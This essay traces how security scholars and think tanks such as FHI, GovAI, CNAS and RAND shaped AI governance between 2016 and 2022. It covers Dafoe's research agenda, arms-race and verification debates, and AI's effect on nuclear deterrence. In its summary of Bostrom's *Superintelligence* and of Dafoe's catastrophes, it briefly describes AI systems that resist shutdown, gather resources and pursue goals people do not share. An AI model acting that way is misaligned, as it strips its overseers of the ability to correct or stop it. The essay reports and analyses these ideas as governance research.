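# How international security scholars and think tanks shaped early AI governance, 2016–2022

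## The field before 2016 and what drew security scholars to it

AI governance is the set of norms, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. The term also covers research on these subjects, which got its first research agenda only around 2017. Between 2016 and 2022, people trained in war, deterrence and arms control moved into the field. They came from political science departments, nuclear policy institutes and the think tanks that advise the Pentagon, and they brought questions about rivalry between states. Grants, job titles and author lists document their arrival well. Their influence is harder to establish, because a person can be present when officials make a decision without having caused it.

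Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who had moved from Yale to Oxford to start a research group on AI governance. In *AI Governance* (2018), he distinguished the field from its sister field, AI safety. On his account, safety researchers work on the technical question of how to build AI, while governance researchers study the institutions around it and ask whether the people in charge have the "goals, incentives, worldview, time, training, resources" to use it for everyone's benefit. An engineer may know how to test a dangerous system for six months, but whether her company will wait that long while a competitor sells its own is a governance question. In a later handbook chapter with the same main title, Dafoe added that governance covers much more than acts of government, since norms and institutions emerge from every part of society.

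### The circle in Oxford

Before 2016, much of the discussion about governing very advanced AI took place around Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. Sandberg (2024) wrote an insider's history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, and warned that it is neither unbiased nor complete. At first the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and spent much of its time on the ethics of human enhancement. Its staff also developed the study of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. AI became a central topic almost by accident, after Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and its chapter on AI outgrew the rest.

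That chapter became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. It argues, roughly, that machines may one day outperform people in almost every field. High intelligence would not guarantee benign goals, and a system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. The book concludes that whoever builds such a system first needs to know how to control it.

Politics matters here because rivals will hurry if being first brings an overwhelming advantage. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, had already presented a mathematical model of a technology race, in which a lead over rivals is so valuable that it tempts competitors to give up safety for speed. None of the three was a scholar of international relations, but FHI's room names recalled the Cold War. The institute named its seminar room after Stanislav Petrov, the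 Soviet officer who may have prevented an accidental nuclear war in 1983, and the room across the hallway after Vasili Arkhipov, who stopped a launch from a Soviet submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

FHI's early money came mostly from outside effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. The movement took shape in Oxford partly through the work of Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, and its influence in those years was mainly intellectual. By Sandberg's figures, the Oxford Martin School, a part of the university that the author James Martin funded, supplied 60% of the institute's money between 2005 and 2016. The reinsurance company Amlin, which wanted research on the risk models that insurers share, gave 20%, and private donors gave the other 20%. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the movement, became FHI's most important funder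 only afterwards, giving £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

The field opened to policy specialists in 2015. After a conference in Puerto Rico that January, Elon Musk gave $10 million for a research programme to be run by the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge announced that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015). Open Philanthropy, which had made AI risk a priority cause in March according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), recommended a further $1,186,000 for the programme.

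In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded nearly $7 million to 37 projects. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists one plainly military study among them, which received $136,000 for work on keeping AI weapons under "meaningful human control". The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre for AI policy. In the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), Cecilia Tilli of the Future of Humanity Institute said growing interest in such research was "enabling policy analysts to engage in the field for the first time".

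*AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces the applicants' project summary, which gives nuclear fission as the example of a technology where policy came after implementation and catastrophic risks followed. By April 2016, Ord had drafted a paper on lessons from the development of the atomic bomb. Participants at a workshop in Oxford that May discussed geopolitical strategy and the possibility that states might develop advanced AI jointly, as they had built the International Space Station. The centre's projects included a plan by Carrick Flynn and Dafoe for a research group on the global politics of AI.

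Philosophers were comparing AI to nuclear weapons before nuclear specialists joined the field, so security scholars do not deserve all the credit or blame for its preoccupation with arms races and nuclear weapons.

### The newcomers and their vocabulary

The political scientists came mostly from international security studies, the part of their discipline that deals with war, deterrence, alliances, arms races and arms control between states. They teach at universities and use historical cases, statistics and formal models to try to explain why states fight or hold back. They write mainly for one another in peer-reviewed journals, and their careers depend on what other scholars think of their work.

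Nuclear policy analysts focus more narrowly on arsenals, the command systems that control them and the treaties that limit them. Some work at universities, others at research institutes or weapons laboratories. Their readers are diplomats, defense officials and the foundations that fund much of the work outside government.

Analysts at defense think tanks write for the military and for the politicians who fund it, and sponsors may review their work before its release. The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, produced *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) for the Joint History and Research Office, a military sponsor. According to the preface, both the sponsor and a Defense Department office reviewed the text before RAND could release it.

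People also move between these think tanks and government. Robert Work, the main figure in that history, retired from the Marine Corps as a colonel in 2001 and joined the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments. He became Under Secretary of the Navy in 2009, ran another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), from 2013, and returned to the Pentagon as Deputy Secretary of Defense in May 2014. University scholars had access to him too. While working out his strategy, Work held meetings and dinners with outside experts, including Stephen Walt and John Mearsheimer, two of the best-known American theorists of international relations. He called these meetings part of his "due diligence", but that does not show whether the professors changed anything.

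The three professions shared a Cold War vocabulary, and four of its terms recur in their writing on AI.

A *security dilemma* arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, Americans feared that they had fallen behind in long-range missiles. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown American officials that the Soviet lead did not exist. The United States still built more than a thousand missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up. Historians still argue over how much of the Soviet build-up was a response to the American one, and most claims that one state's build-up caused another's are similarly hard to settle.

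*Strategic stability* is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first or by rushing to build more weapons. The missile submarine is the standard example. From 1960 the United States kept nuclear missiles on submarines at sea, where an attacker could not expect to find them all, so a surprise attack could not prevent retaliation. Dafoe worried that advanced AI could undo such stability by giving one side an extreme first-strike advantage or by speeding up a crisis beyond what people can manage.

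The *offense–defense balance* is how easy a technology makes attacking compared with defending. Ballistic missiles favored the attacker because adding warheads cost less than adding interceptors to stop them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting each to two missile defense sites, partly because they expected that if one side built more defenses, the other would just add warheads.

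*Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived next to a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia and examined what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. AI has nothing as easy to inspect as a missile plant. Dafoe classes it as a general-purpose technology, one used across the whole economy, like electricity. He adds that arms control is especially difficult where peaceful and military uses are inseparable.

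### What made AI look like a security subject

The Pentagon was interested in AI before most professors were. In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced an initiative that soon became known as the Third Offset. It drew on two Cold War precedents, in which the United States offset the larger Soviet army with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the mid-1970s. China and Russia now had precision weapons of their own, and Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work wanted a new technical lead over both.

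Accounts of how central AI was to the strategy differed and changed over time. Hagel named no technology in his speech. Gentile and colleagues found contradictory views among the leaders of the effort, with Work the most explicit about AI, machine learning and autonomous vehicles. In Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), he described the core of the strategy as "a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". Breaking Defense reported that the 2017 budget included up to $15 billion for experimentation, and that a cluster of AI-related technologies was emerging as the new offset. It also reported that Work doubted the lead would last, because commercial firms were driving the advances, software crosses borders easily, and Russia and China could exploit the same technologies. A defense planner who accepts this reasoning has to consider companies and foreign laboratories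 as well as weapons, which brings the planner close to the concerns of AI governance.

Think tanks had done much of the groundwork. In the 1990s, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments and the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had run war games featuring partly autonomous unmanned vehicles and an opponent modeled on a rising China. In January 2014, two years before AI became front-page news, Work and Shawn Brimley published a CNAS report on preparing for war in "the Robotic Age". It is less certain whether such work changed policy. Gentile and colleagues think the Third Offset may not have directly caused the Pentagon's turn toward great-power competition but almost certainly contributed significantly to it. Their history had a Defense Department sponsor and relies on interviews with Work and his colleagues, so it may give him a larger role than other records would.

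AlphaGo reached a far wider public. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built the program to play Go, a board game with deep roots in China. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol four games to one. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, in a book extract on TVO, put the Chinese audience at more than 280 million. In May 2017 the program beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, in China, where the authorities blocked live coverage, according to Axios (2017). Two months later China's cabinet, the State Council, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan.

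Western commentators linked the two events by calling AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", but the evidence was thin. Axios, Quartz and CNAS (2017) all relied on the same *New York Times* report, in which two unnamed professors who had advised the government said that the Go defeats played a part. Writers at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy think tank, later stated as fact that the match had taught China that AI would be critical to economic and military superiority. The professors may well have been right, but China had already adopted a three-year AI programme in 2016, a year before Ke Jie lost, and the drafters of the 2017 plan gave a different reason for haste.

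In its AI plan, which DigiChina published in English as *Full Translation* (2017) twelve days after the plan's release, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition." It observed that the major developed countries were making AI a national strategy to protect their security, and concluded that China had to seize the initiative. American analysts then cited the plan as a reason for the United States to do more. Scholars of the security dilemma would recognize this pattern, which helps explain why the plan interested them.

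The State Council set targets in three steps:

- by 2020, AI "in step with globally advanced levels" and a core industry worth more than 150 billion yuan;
- by 2025, major breakthroughs in basic theory and a core industry worth more than 400 billion yuan;
- by 2030, the position of the world's primary AI innovation center and a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

Axios described the plan's first target as catching up with the United States, in an article whose web address described China as declaring "AI war". The translated text is less martial. It does call for stronger national defense and for two-way transfer between military and civilian research. But it also discusses economic growth, an aging population and public services at length, and acknowledges that China lagged in high-end chips, core algorithms and top talent. The translators' companion analysis, DigiChina's *China's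 Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), also described a commercial craze that included Shanghai metro advertisements for AI-taught English lessons. The text supported reading the plan as an industrial policy or as a bid for strategic advantage. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, later wrote that governments and markets worldwide took notice of the plan.

Meanwhile, a separate community was studying automated decisions that already affected people. Computer scientists held the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in 2014, and the subject had its own conference by 2018. In May 2016, reporters at the American newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of software that courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. They found that, among people who did not go on to reoffend, the software had labeled Black defendants high risk at almost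 twice the rate of white defendants. The vendor disputed the method, and researchers argued for years over how to define a fair prediction. These researchers came largely from computer science, law and sociology. They typically studied decisions about individuals, such as those on bail, loans or jobs, while security scholars usually started with rivalry between states. Some of them later became critics of the security approach.

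## The Yale and Oxford group and its 2018 research agenda

Allan Dafoe studied war before he turned to AI. The Oxford Martin School's short profile, *Allan Dafoe*, describes his work at Yale as research on peace among the great powers. He studied why liberal states stay at peace with one another and how reputation and honor motivate war. He also developed statistical methods for separating causes from coincidences, and taught the final statistics course in Yale's political science doctorate.

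At an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017, Dafoe said that superhuman AI in strategically relevant fields would probably arrive within several decades, and that scholars urgently needed to study "AI grand strategy". In security studies, grand strategy means how a state uses its military, economic and diplomatic resources to pursue its highest aims. CISAC, Stanford's center for international security, announced a talk by Dafoe titled *Governing the AI Revolution*. In slides with the same title, he assured machine learning researchers that people can pay attention to a risk without thinking it probable. In October 2018 he presented his research agenda to Oxford's international relations colloquium.

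### From Yale to Oxford

Accounts of when the group began differ. On its website, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) says it was founded at Yale in 2016 and became an academic center at Oxford in 2018. Sandberg writes that Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program. These dates probably mark stages in the development of one group. The 2016 plan was for a group on the global politics of AI. The Oxford program followed, and GovAI's 2018 annual report introduced the name "Center", partly to signal growth. The timing of Dafoe's own move is also unclear. His Oxford Martin School profile places his Yale professorship before 2016, but he still held a post at Yale when the first grants arrived in 2017.

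Those grants came from Open Philanthropy, which recommended two gifts totaling $299,320 to Yale. They paid for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, as well as salary, relocation and health insurance for Dafoe, who was to spend part of the next year working at FHI. Open Philanthropy later recommended £323,646, then about $430,000, to Oxford for the same research. GovAI's 2018 report also lists $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute and a $250,000 grant, shared with the political scientist Baobao Zhang, from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. GovAI thanks no defense ministry in the report. A funder close to effective altruism paid to bring Dafoe, a security scholar, to Oxford, so his profession did not push its way into AI governance from outside.

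The group was small. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview by 80,000 Hours, a careers organization in the effective altruism movement, Dafoe spoke of almost a dozen people. It had five full-time researchers, according to the 2018 report. By 2020, GovAI had nine researchers and 21 affiliates. Its first fellowship, in 2019, drew over 250 applications for five places.

The recruits had varied backgrounds. Carrick Flynn had a law degree from Yale and, according to Sandberg, first came to FHI as a volunteer doing the most menial office tasks. Jade Leung wrote an Oxford doctoral thesis on how control over aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography had shifted as each technology matured. Jeffrey Ding studied Chinese technology policy, Remco Zwetsloot compiled a syllabus on AI and international security, and Ben Garfinkel worked on cryptography and on the offense–defense balance.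 Affiliates included an economist, an ethicist and a specialist in privacy technology.

The visitors focused much more on security. In 2019 GovAI hosted Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who spoke on autonomous weapons and deterrence, and Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Other guests that year included Robert Trager, Sarah Kreps and Joslyn Barnhart, who all study international conflict. In January 2020 the group held a workshop on AI and international stability with CNAS.

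Members soon took jobs elsewhere. The 2020 report lists Flynn and Zwetsloot at CSET, the Georgetown think tank, and Miles Brundage and the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe at the AI company OpenAI. Zhang went on to teach political science at Syracuse University. The Centre left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit under Garfinkel. According to Sandberg, it left to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions. As of 2026, GovAI has offices in Washington and London and says most of its work concerns what general-purpose AI means for security and the economy.

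Dafoe, whose research agenda covered how firms might behave in an AI race, is now Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours that his team tests large models for dangerous capabilities, forecasts when such capabilities will appear and plans how to manage them. That work led to the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for handling extreme risks.

### The agenda and its four catastrophes

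Dafoe drafted *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in July 2017 and released version 1.0 on August 27, 2018. The 53-page document is mostly a list of questions, and Dafoe warns in the preface that it can feel like a "firehose". He explains that it concentrates on extreme risks because markets are less likely to deal with them and because the intended readers, many of them effective altruists, already gave them priority. He adds that this focus does not necessarily mean extreme outcomes are likely, or even that they matter most.

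Dafoe introduces the governance problem with a hypothetical scenario. A year from now, a leading laboratory concludes that, with a big push, it could develop superhuman abilities in strategic fields within 6 to 24 months. The fields might include lie detection, hacking, persuasion or AI research, and nobody knows which abilities will come first or how they will combine. Dafoe asks what the laboratory should do and how governments should respond. He defines the governance problem as preparing for this case and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI.

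He divides the research into three clusters and compares the whole task to building a new city:

- *Technical landscape* covers what AI can do, how fast it is improving and how hard it is to make safe. In the city, this is the price and strength of steel.
- *AI politics* covers what firms, governments, researchers and publics want and how they may harm one another. Here the developers, residents and businesses quarrel over the plan.
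- *Ideal governance* asks what people would build if they could cooperate, which corresponds to the master plan.

International security is one of three chapters in the politics cluster and takes up about seven pages. The technical cluster is by far the longest, at 19 pages. Ideal governance, which Dafoe calls the least developed part, gets four. Dafoe gives security more weight than its length suggests. He introduces the security questions with the words "potentially most importantly". He also considers questions about domestic politics less relevant if human-level AI arrives within ten years, but makes no such reservation about security.

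The agenda names four sources of catastrophe. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule very hard to overthrow, because a dictator with robot soldiers no longer needs officers willing to shoot. Great powers could enter a nuclear war by accident or deliberately, for example if a state that expects a rival to overtake it launches a preventive war. Machines far more capable than people could pursue goals that people do not share. Competition could gradually erode what people value, since each actor must keep giving up some of what it cares about to remain competitive.

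Only preventive and accidental war come straight from security studies. The argument about machines with the wrong goals is Bostrom's, and he had described the slow loss of values as early as 2004. Dafoe thanks Daniel Dewey, a former safety researcher at FHI, for suggesting this clear statement of the risks. Dafoe treats all four as externalities, the economist's term for harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. On this view, rivals could bring on a catastrophe without being wicked or stupid, and better institutions could in principle prevent it.

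### Inside the chapter on international security

Dafoe begins chapter 6 with threats expected in the coming years: autonomous weapons, AI-assisted hacking and political influence campaigns. He sees many of them as "lite" versions of later, larger dangers. For example, an agreement on today's drones could serve as practice for one on much stronger systems. For further reading he recommends Zwetsloot's syllabus and four works, each written or co-written by Horowitz or Paul Scharre of CNAS. One of the four grew out of a workshop at FHI.

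Dafoe next considers state control. In 2018 most basic AI research was open, since researchers build careers on publishing. He asks when a government might close it, what legal tools it has for doing so, and how companies and scientists would respond if a government "securitized" AI by treating it as a matter of national security. The chapter's tentative advice is that if a race is likely, and if it is more dangerous when the competitors are close together, the leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. This advice depends heavily on the second condition. Secrecy may also alarm rivals, who can no longer see what the leader is doing.

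Dafoe tests that assumption in the chapter's discussion of race dynamics. He understands a technology race much as *Racing to the Precipice* did, but adds transparency and democratic control to what competitors may sacrifice for speed. He calls it plausible that a narrow lead makes a race more dangerous but asks whether the conclusion is robust, citing in a footnote an economic model in which the race is fiercest when the competitors are far apart. He also asks whether a leader can know that it leads, which states might form a coalition, and what could set off a race, such as another Sputnik or a letter like the one in which Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard alerted President Roosevelt to the atomic bomb. He asks readers to compare AI with nuclear weapons and with electrification, and to consider where each comparison fails. Dafoe cites a paper on the harm that talk of an "AI race" can do,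 so he knew the objection when he chose the term.

The last part covers how to avoid or end a race using the tools of arms control, which range from unwritten norms to agreements, treaties and permanent institutions. Dafoe conjectures that six conditions make cooperation more likely, and assesses how well AI meets each one.

| Cooperation is more likely when | How AI looked to Dafoe in 2018 |
|---|---|
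| Both sides see a strong interest in agreeing | Possibly favorable, if they come to see racing as an existential risk |
| They otherwise trust each other | Favorable, since China and the West got on better than the rivals in other arms races |
| They agree on what compliance means | Unfavorable |
| They can check compliance easily, publicly and fast | Unfavorable, though technical inventions may help |
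| A cheater could do little damage before others react | Unfavorable, though technical inventions may help |
| Neither side has much other reason to cheat | Unfavorable |

The entry on damage depends on "breakout time", a term from nuclear diplomacy for how long a state needs to obtain a weapon after breaking an agreement. A long breakout time lets other states respond, but with software it could be very short.

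Verification matters to both of those entries, and Dafoe connects this old arms control problem to computer science. Inspectors need to see enough to be sure that a laboratory is complying, but the laboratory will not admit them if they could learn its secrets. In the technical cluster, he asks how far outsiders could observe that a system is safe without intruding. He also suggests that AI-assisted surveillance could help monitor an agreement. Cryptography might allow analysts to search data for a violation without reading the rest. In 2018 these ideas still needed research before anyone could write them into a treaty.

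Dafoe then describes four kinds of international body, each stronger than the one before. A safety agency would only set standards, which he thinks is feasible and almost certainly worth doing. A body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency would also verify compliance and authorize states to punish violators. A stronger one would have the means to enforce the rules itself. The strongest would develop advanced AI under its own monopoly, as American officials proposed for nuclear materials in 1946. That proposal failed, and the Centre later studied it in detail. Dafoe openly acknowledges the danger of such a body and asks how to build one that wouldn't slide into tyranny.

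### Which questions came from where

Dafoe's footnotes suggest that Oxford philosophers had largely defined the problem before he arrived, and that security scholars supplied most of the proposed remedies. The first model he cites on the race is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Bostrom and his colleagues, and he also cites Bostrom's paper on whether to publish AI research openly. For ways to escape a race, he draws on the political scientist Joseph Nye's work on norms for cyberweapons, legal scholarship about arms control, and a study of the experts behind the 1972 treaty on missile defense. For the worry about nuclear retaliation, he cites a RAND paper and an article in the journal *International Security*.

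Securitization is a term from international relations, but the idea that one racer might "stabilize" the world on its own, by preventing anyone from building world-destroying technology, comes from Bostrom's circle. So does the related question of what properties a future world hegemon should have. A specialist in arms control would normally start from two or more states that have to coexist.

The acknowledgments show a similar mix. Danzig, Trager and two other scholars of international relations, Kenneth Schultz and Duncan Snidal, appear in the general list. Those Dafoe thanks "especially" include Bostrom, Toby Ord, Carl Shulman, the AI researcher Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy. The acknowledgments don't show who proposed which question, but they suggest that security scholars did not write the field's first agenda alone.

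### When security overrides economics

The influence of security thinking is clearest at the end of the chapter on economics, where Dafoe writes that research on international political economy matters most as long as AI brings no strategic military benefit. Once it does, he writes, the logic of security will "likely dominate, or at least heavily shape" economic considerations.

This reasoning is familiar in international relations. Suppose an American company sells chips to a Chinese buyer and both profit. An economist would see a gain for both countries, but if the chips also improve missiles, a defense official would ask which country gains more, because China could use its gains to threaten the United States. The official may then forbid the sale, even though it would have made both countries richer. No authority stands above states to protect the weaker one, so each has reason to think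 this way even when it wishes the other no harm.

Dafoe hedges this forecast carefully and adds that many economic insights also apply to security. But he offers no case to support the forecast, and he seems to assume that one could tell when the military benefit begins. That is doubtful for a general-purpose technology, because the same advance may improve both advertising and military targeting. A student who believes the forecast will treat trade, jobs and market power as interim topics and look for the lasting questions in security. Dafoe did not want states to behave as he predicted. At the end of the agenda he calls it "foolish to squabble over relative gains" if doing so makes safe development less likely.

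### Joint work: The Malicious Use of AI

The FHI title on Dafoe's reading list was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018. Its 26 authors came from a mixture of professions. Brundage, then at FHI, and Shahar Avin of the existential risk centre in Cambridge led the report. Their co-authors included Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI, Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), and Scharre and Gregory Allen of CNAS. According to Sandberg, the report grew out of the workshop that FHI organized in 2017.

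*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* examined what criminals, terrorists and governments could do with AI over the following few years, and sorted the threats into digital, physical and political. Digital threats included fraudulent emails that software tailors to each victim, physical threats included swarms of small drones, and political threats included faked video and mass surveillance. The report urged AI researchers to consider misuse before publishing and to learn from computer security, where people who find a flaw often tell the manufacturer before making it public.

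GovAI says that it and FHI "incubated and largely prepared" the report, and that over 50 outlets covered it. GovAI made these claims in an annual report to its supporters, so it is not a neutral source, but if the first is right, the think tank authors contributed to a project that Oxford ran. The topic suited both AI researchers, who could discuss it without taking a position on superintelligence, and defense analysts, who already thought about how adversaries use new tools.

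A year later OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and withheld the full version out of concern about misuse. According to GovAI's 2019 report, Brundage was also an author of that announcement. The argument may have reached OpenAI from Oxford through him, although the company might have made the same choice without the earlier report. Toby Shevlane and Dafoe soon questioned that report's analogy to computer security. They argued that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders repair it, but that a society's vulnerability to convincing lies is harder to repair.

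### What had changed by 2022

Dafoe revisited the field in the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. Two of the handbook's seven editors, Zhang and the economist Anton Korinek, had worked with the Centre. In the chapter, Dafoe recommends looking at AI in three ways: as a general-purpose technology, as an information technology and as an "intelligence technology", a class that includes bureaucracies, markets and military general staffs. He had already introduced AI to an audience as a general-purpose technology in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019). An essay from the Future of Humanity Institute then described that perspective as the one closest to the views of most economists and policy analysts.

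The four catastrophes remain, but they have changed. The first is now "inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism", which covers falling wages and polarized media as well as the surveillance state. For readers who find uncontrolled AI far-fetched, Dafoe compares it to the trouble societies have always had controlling powerful bodies that act on their behalf, such as armies and corporations. Sometimes societies fail, as in a military coup. An AI system would be another such body, and experts on constitutions and corporate oversight would have relevant knowledge. The comparison is useful because it brings political science to a problem that mostly AI researchers had studied.

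Dafoe also devotes several paragraphs to algorithmic discrimination, whereas no heading in the 2018 agenda mentions it. He uses ProPublica's analysis of court software to argue that societies have not agreed on what makes a decision fair. He calls the supposed conflict between AI ethics and research on existential risk unhelpful and often misplaced, and asks for work on present problems that will also help with extreme ones.

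The chapter still treats great-power rivalry as the hardest problem, and explains why in the terms of his old discipline. States live in anarchy, meaning that no higher authority can make and enforce laws among them, so any bargain may be reopened by force. His description of the rivalry did change. He finds the word "arms" in "AI arms race" largely inaccurate, since most of the activity concerns supply chains, industry, scientific capacity and prestige. This fits awkwardly with the 2018 forecast. Governments were now conducting much of their security competition by economic means, so security had not simply overridden economics. His examples include American efforts to keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China and a planned subsidy of about $50 billion for chipmaking in the United States. Relations with China had counted in favor of an agreement in 2018 but no longer did.

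Dafoe also estimates how much risk rational leaders might accept. He models the race as a war of attrition, a game in which two players keep raising the risk they accept until one gives up. Under standard assumptions, each player loses, on average, a third of what it expects the prize to be worth. If a leader thinks that winning the AI race would improve on the present by as much as nuclear war would worsen it, the leader would accept a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, because the expected loss from that risk equals a third of the prize.

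The result illustrates a mechanism and is not an estimate, because it depends on an assumed value for the prize that nobody can measure. The one-third figure is also an average, so some players would go further. Dafoe lists reasons why reality could be worse. Leaders may not understand the game they are in, or each side may think its own conduct safe and the other's reckless. A proud leader may also lose more by backing down than the prize was ever worth. This last reason applies the Yale research on honor as a motive for war to AI.

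Dafoe had become less hopeful about remedies. He still wanted norms, treaties and neutral bodies to check compliance, but now listed reasons why military AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. One was that a country that can already retaliate with nuclear weapons gains little from its 300th warhead, so it can stop building more. Each improvement in AI may continue to bring an advantage, in which case no side would reach a point where it has enough.

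The chapter ends with military analysts of the late 1920s who thought that bombers carrying poison gas would transform war. Dafoe argues that they were wrong about the weapon and the date but right about the logic, which nuclear weapons later made real. He grants that confident predictions of nuclear apocalypse were also mistaken, but he still suspects that increasingly powerful technology and great-power competition cannot coexist forever, a claim that no single year without a catastrophe could refute.

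## Nuclear policy analysts and lessons drawn from nuclear weapons

Nuclear expertise entered early AI governance in two ways. Analysts at security institutes studied how AI would affect nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. Researchers who already worried about advanced AI looked to the history of the atomic bomb for evidence about how governments handle a dangerous new technology. Dafoe drew much of his research agenda's advice on ending an AI race from nuclear arms control.

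### What AI might do to deterrence

Edward Geist, whose earlier work dealt with Soviet civil defense, argued in 2016 that it was already too late to stop an AI arms race and that states should try to manage it. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz places Geist among the writers who recognized that limits on software would be hard to verify and looked instead to the softer parts of Cold War arms control, such as norms, openness about military programs and communities of experts. Confidence-building measures, the Pugwash conferences of scientists and the theory that complex systems inevitably have accidents also came into AI governance from the nuclear field.

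Geist then took the question to a larger group at RAND with Andrew Lohn, an engineer who, according to the World Economic Forum (2018), had used AI to route drones and identify whale calls. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, drew on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 to look ahead to 2040:

- In Santa Monica on May 1, 16 people, many of them RAND researchers, worked through imagined crises. In one, Pakistan used small nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw. The participants then asked which uses of AI would interest the states involved.
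- In San Francisco on May 25, prominent AI specialists from companies, universities and nonprofits met weapons experts from the national laboratories. Of the 19 participants, seven described themselves as being in AI, five in national security, three in both and four in neither.
- In Arlington, Virginia, on June 9, the 15 participants included people from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department's arms control bureau. Eight focused on nuclear issues and five on AI, though most of the five worked on policy.

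Officials therefore heard the arguments directly, but Geist and Lohn do not claim that any official changed a policy as a result.

The main argument concerns missiles on trucks and trains, which Russia and China rely on heavily because accurate weapons have made fixed silos vulnerable. Like missiles on submarines, these mobile missiles are hard to find, so their owner does not have to act quickly in a crisis.

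A rival might use AI to combine data from many sensors and track a country's missile launchers. Unable to tell how well the system works, the country's leaders may build more warheads, plan to fire as soon as they detect an attack, or feel pressure to strike first before they lose their missiles. Even a rival with no intention of attacking could win concessions because the country fears that it might. Geist and Lohn add that a capability that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that already does.

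Their calculations show why such a system would struggle in practice. A launcher keeps moving while a warhead is in flight, so knowing exactly where it was at the moment of firing is not enough. With a flight time of ten minutes, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads for each launcher. One or two cruise missiles fired from close by could be enough. At very short range even conventional weapons might work, and a threat to use those is easier to believe than a nuclear one.

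So an attacker would have to station its weapons near the launchers, which the other side would find extremely alarming. But states can see and count weapons near their borders. Geist and Lohn suggest a verifiable agreement to keep them a certain distance away, which would reduce the danger without anyone having to inspect an AI system.

### Where the participants disagreed

Geist and Lohn sort the experts' opinions into three camps. *Complacents* thought the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance were too hard for AI, even in 2040. *Alarmists* thought AI would make existing forces vulnerable or that rivals would believe it had. Some of them wanted to keep algorithms out of nuclear decisions altogether. *Subversionists* expected adversaries to trick the machines.

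In San Francisco, a subgroup of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track missile launchers well enough to threaten them. Perhaps surprisingly, the subgroup that disagreed included a prominent expert on AI systems that generate realistic fakes. Its members argued that most machine learning is inherently open to manipulation, so states could use fakes and decoys to hide their missiles. Participants at the Arlington workshop discussed this objection but reached no consensus, perhaps because most of them did not know the techniques well.

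Deception could help or harm stability. A country confident that it can fool an enemy's tracking system may again trust its launchers to survive, but one that believes it can hide a first strike from the enemy's warning system may be more willing to launch one.

Participants also disagreed about whether leaders would let AI advise them on decisions about nuclear war. Some were sure they never would, while others could easily imagine it, and the split seemed to be generational. A reliable system might prevent false alarms like the one in 1983, when Soviet equipment reported an American attack. But nobody has ever fought a nuclear exchange, so such a system would have no real record to learn from.

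Geist and Lohn write that participants agreed overall that AI could upset nuclear stability by 2040. That claim calls for some caution, since Complacents expected little to change. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, so the workshops may have underrepresented the Complacent view. They also set aside superintelligence, the possibility that mattered most at Oxford, because they reasoned that it would either save humanity or destroy it, and nuclear strategy would hardly matter in either case.

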